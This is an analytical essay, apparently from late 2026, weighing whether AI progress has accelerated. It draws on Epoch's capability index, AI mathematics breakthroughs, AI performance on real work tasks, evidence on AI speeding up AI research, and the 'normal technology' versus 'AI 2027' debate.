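That 8% is the base rate per technology, not per year, so the chance of a leap in any particular year is much lower. But AI has many measures. If 50 of them were independent and each had an 8% chance of a leap, the chance of at least one leap would be 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or over 98%. Real measures of AI overlap, so the true chance is lower, but someone who looks through dozens of tests for the most dramatic one will still probably find something that resembles a discontinuity.

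### A steeper trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of AI's capabilities. It uses the results of models that took several tests to estimate each test's difficulty, then gives each model a single score. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

A record on such an index can follow several patterns. In this invented example, the index has been rising by 10 points a year.

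| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady trend** | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| **Steeper trend after year 2** | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| **Jump in year 3** | 110 | 120 | 170 | 180 |

A smaller jump, to 140 in year 3, would look like the steeper trend until the score for year 4 came in. One surprising model therefore isn't enough to tell whether AI has made a one-off gain or started to improve faster.

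Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested these patterns on four measures. It fitted eight curves to the early scores, used each to predict later scores, and compared the errors. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is about two to three times as steep. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

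The initial jump in Epoch's scores was small. The best model in June 2024 scored 130, and at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the top score would have reached about 131.4 by mid-September. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6, which is 5.2 points higher, or about ten months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts only counts jumps worth at least ten years of progress. The faster progress since the jump has mattered far more, adding about 16 extra points over two years, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate.

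The date and size of the change depend on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which extended the index back to 2021, found that progress sped up in April 2024, before reasoning models came out, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and AI companies can use those checks to train their models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a situation that companies haven't trained for much. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

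Records have risen even faster in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, the record should have reached about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of that pace.

Some of that lead may come from changes in the index. Lee had given Astra's score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move earlier scores by a few points. If the same revision added three points to Fable 5.2's score, that model was only about two months ahead. The record may have begun to rise even faster, but two models are too few to tell.

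The length of software tasks that AI can complete shows a similar change. According to Epoch, it began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months, for example, to five. Anthropic's Mythos model doubled METR's record in May 2026, but at this faster rate a doubling represents only months of progress.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Five years ago AI struggled with primary-school word problems. In July 2025 it reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open research problems.

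*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. The papers include a complete, computer-checked proof for 42% of the 372. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A typical result used about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that this cost between $100 and $1,000.

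The most surprising result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If it is true, certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, all lie on a single line down the middle of a strip. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side.

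This greatly lowers the proven limit on the error in a standard formula for counting primes. There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Leaving out smaller factors, the October result limits the formula's error to roughly 10²¹, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹². *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models on 20 November, only six weeks after the October result.

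Experienced mathematicians had not expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that the October result on the Riemann hypothesis had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues likewise describe the proof about zeros as making two existing methods compatible. AI may therefore have solved many of these problems by combining known ideas from more fields than any one person knows. That would still be a new ability, since the people who invented the ideas had not connected them.

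djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Since fewer than 32 fell from 1992 to 2025, the average over those 34 years was at most 31/34, or 0.91 a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would take at least 35 years. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), which summarises the analysis, puts the gain at about 25 years. Either figure is well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and well below a century.

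AI was clearly responsible for most of this. Of the 95 problems in the top 300 solved in 2026, people working without AI solved seven. Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs that a statement always holds. djbinder counts a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 as counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

But a leap in the number of solved problems doesn't require a leap in ability. Open problems are the ones people haven't solved, so a model can improve for years without solving any. Suppose that 1,000 open problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 160 to 200 on a scale like Epoch's, with 25 problems per point. A model that starts at 150 and gains 14 points a year solves none of them for about nine months, then solves 350 a year. The number of solutions jumps even though the model improves at the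 same rate throughout, much as aeroplanes did before 1919.

Epoch's scores fit this explanation reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index, only four points above the overall score that Lee gives it. That gap equals three to four months of progress at the current pace. A change in effort may have contributed too. The Paris Gun shot 25 times as high as any earlier weapon, but Grace suggests that armies could have built something like it well before the First World War and had no use for it. Similarly, the number of solutions depends partly on how many problems AI companies try.

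Progress could also slow once AI has solved the problems within its reach. Ship sizes and building heights both stalled after a leap. It took about forty years to build a ship that was larger than the *Great Eastern* by many measures, and almost four thousand to build anything taller than the tallest pyramid.

### The same models at ordinary work

In November 2026 Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two have almost the same score on Epoch's index. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts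 and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

A model can do badly here and still prove famous theorems, partly because the standards differ. OpenAI's model fell short of a full solution on about 94% of the problems it tried, but its successes made October 2026 famous. An employee whose reports were bad 94% of the time would lose the job. Mathematics is also easier to check, because a computer can confirm a formal proof line by line, whereas a manager has to read a report to find out that it missed the point.

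Epoch's staff are specialists who chose tasks from their own jobs, so they set a demanding standard. One organisation's work is also a small sample. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat Epoch's index as a measure of how much of a job AI can do.

Mathematical results may take a long time to affect anything else. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool for processing signals, but the improvement is so slight that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Aaronson still thinks the results matter, because people who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them.

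### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI did much of the work of improving AI, each generation could help build the next one sooner. Some people expect progress to accelerate sharply mainly because of this feedback loop. The speed-up since 2024 is weak evidence for the loop, because human researchers developed reasoning models before AI could do much research, and a new training method can make the trend steeper on its own.

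In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

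Faster coding speeds up only part of research. Suppose that coding takes 40% of a project, and that choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting them takes the other 60%. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4% + 60% = 64% as long, so researchers can complete about 1.6 times as many projects. This may be why Google saw no clear change, and it is a reason to be cautious about Kwa's estimate that AI agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Even if output did rise that much, better models would not necessarily arrive sooner.

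On 29 November The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This statement and the one from a month earlier could both be true, although the change sounds like a reversal. Kavukcuoglu was promoting models that the company had just released, and the quote doesn't quantify "major factor".

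Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months, and each step makes AI helpful enough to cut the time for the next by 20%. The second step takes 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7, so ten steps take 54 months instead of 120. But researchers may also use up the easier ideas as they go. If each step requires 25% more work than the last, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and every step still takes 12 months. The company's index would then show a steady trend, even though AI was doing a growing share of the research and progress would slow without it.

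Deciding which experiments to run is one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They compared the model with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts and found that it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at that time was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

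Of these results, this one best supports the view that AI will accelerate its own development, because computing power is expensive and limits how many experiments a lab can run. But eight tasks that outsiders can set and score are probably tidier than a lab's own research. Models chose experiments well on those tasks, yet a month later other models failed to meet Epoch's standard on different research tasks. The two results don't conflict, but generalising from either one is risky.

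In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how likely a large acceleration in AI progress was. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, about "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in the methods for using it. For example, a model that uses twice the computing power, with methods that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

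Eight experts and a group of superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. With eight experts, the median depends only on the middle two answers, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The participants made their forecasts before the events of 2026, and up to then forecasters had mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests.

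### Normal technology or automated research?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument against a sudden transformation. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and from the adoption of those products. Even if the methods improve quickly, companies have to find uses for them, retrain people and reorganise their work. In areas such as medicine, they also have to show that the product is safe. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades too.

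The opposing view is that AI research is unusually easy to automate. It happens largely on computers, its results can be tested by other programs, and the companies that make the new tools would also be the ones using them. AI research could therefore be automated even if hospitals and factories were slow to change. Once AI had improved itself enough, it could also help with slower work, such as designing robots or reorganising a business. The *AI 2027* scenario is the most detailed version of this argument.

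The two sides agreed on much of what to expect in the near future. In a joint article from late 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and that it might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. Most of what happened in 2026 matches that description. A year in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis but can't write an acceptable report for Epoch was about equally likely on either view, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

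Their predictions differ more clearly on the speed of research. In *AI 2027*, AI assistants make the leading lab's progress on methods 50% faster by early 2026. Google's October report counts against this, though Google may not have been the leading lab. Kavukcuoglu's statement and the *TasteVal* results suggest that this speedup may have come later in the year. That would fit the AI Futures Project's own view that the world is running somewhat behind the scenario. This explanation is reasonable so far, but it will become an excuse if the predicted dates for the scenario's main events keep getting later.

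Narayanan and Kapoor gave no timetable for 2026, which makes their view harder to refute. AI's small measured effect on employment and productivity and the small share of work tasks it assists with both fit their view well. The mathematics results are also consistent with it, since a proof is progress in methods and nobody had to reorganise a business to use it. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue fits less well, because it shows some customers adopting AI faster than the comparison with electric motors suggests.

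"AI as Normal Technology" makes one prediction that people can test now. It says AI won't be able to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the uncertainty is inherent in the events. AI has since drawn roughly level with superforecasters on one forecasting test. That result is compatible with the prediction, but a clear AI lead on questions about elections and wars would refute it.

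The METR pilot suggests that the disagreement about research could be settled if AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. When the superforecasters assumed this would happen, their median chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%. That was close to the experts' median, which rose only from 20% to 20.5% under the same assumption. Assuming success on projects lasting a day changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

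The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what an acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed AI progress would become three or ten times as fast, but this didn't close the gap. Many experts took such an acceleration to mean AI could do almost any intellectual work, and expected huge changes to follow. The superforecasters pointed to physical limits and human intervention, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.
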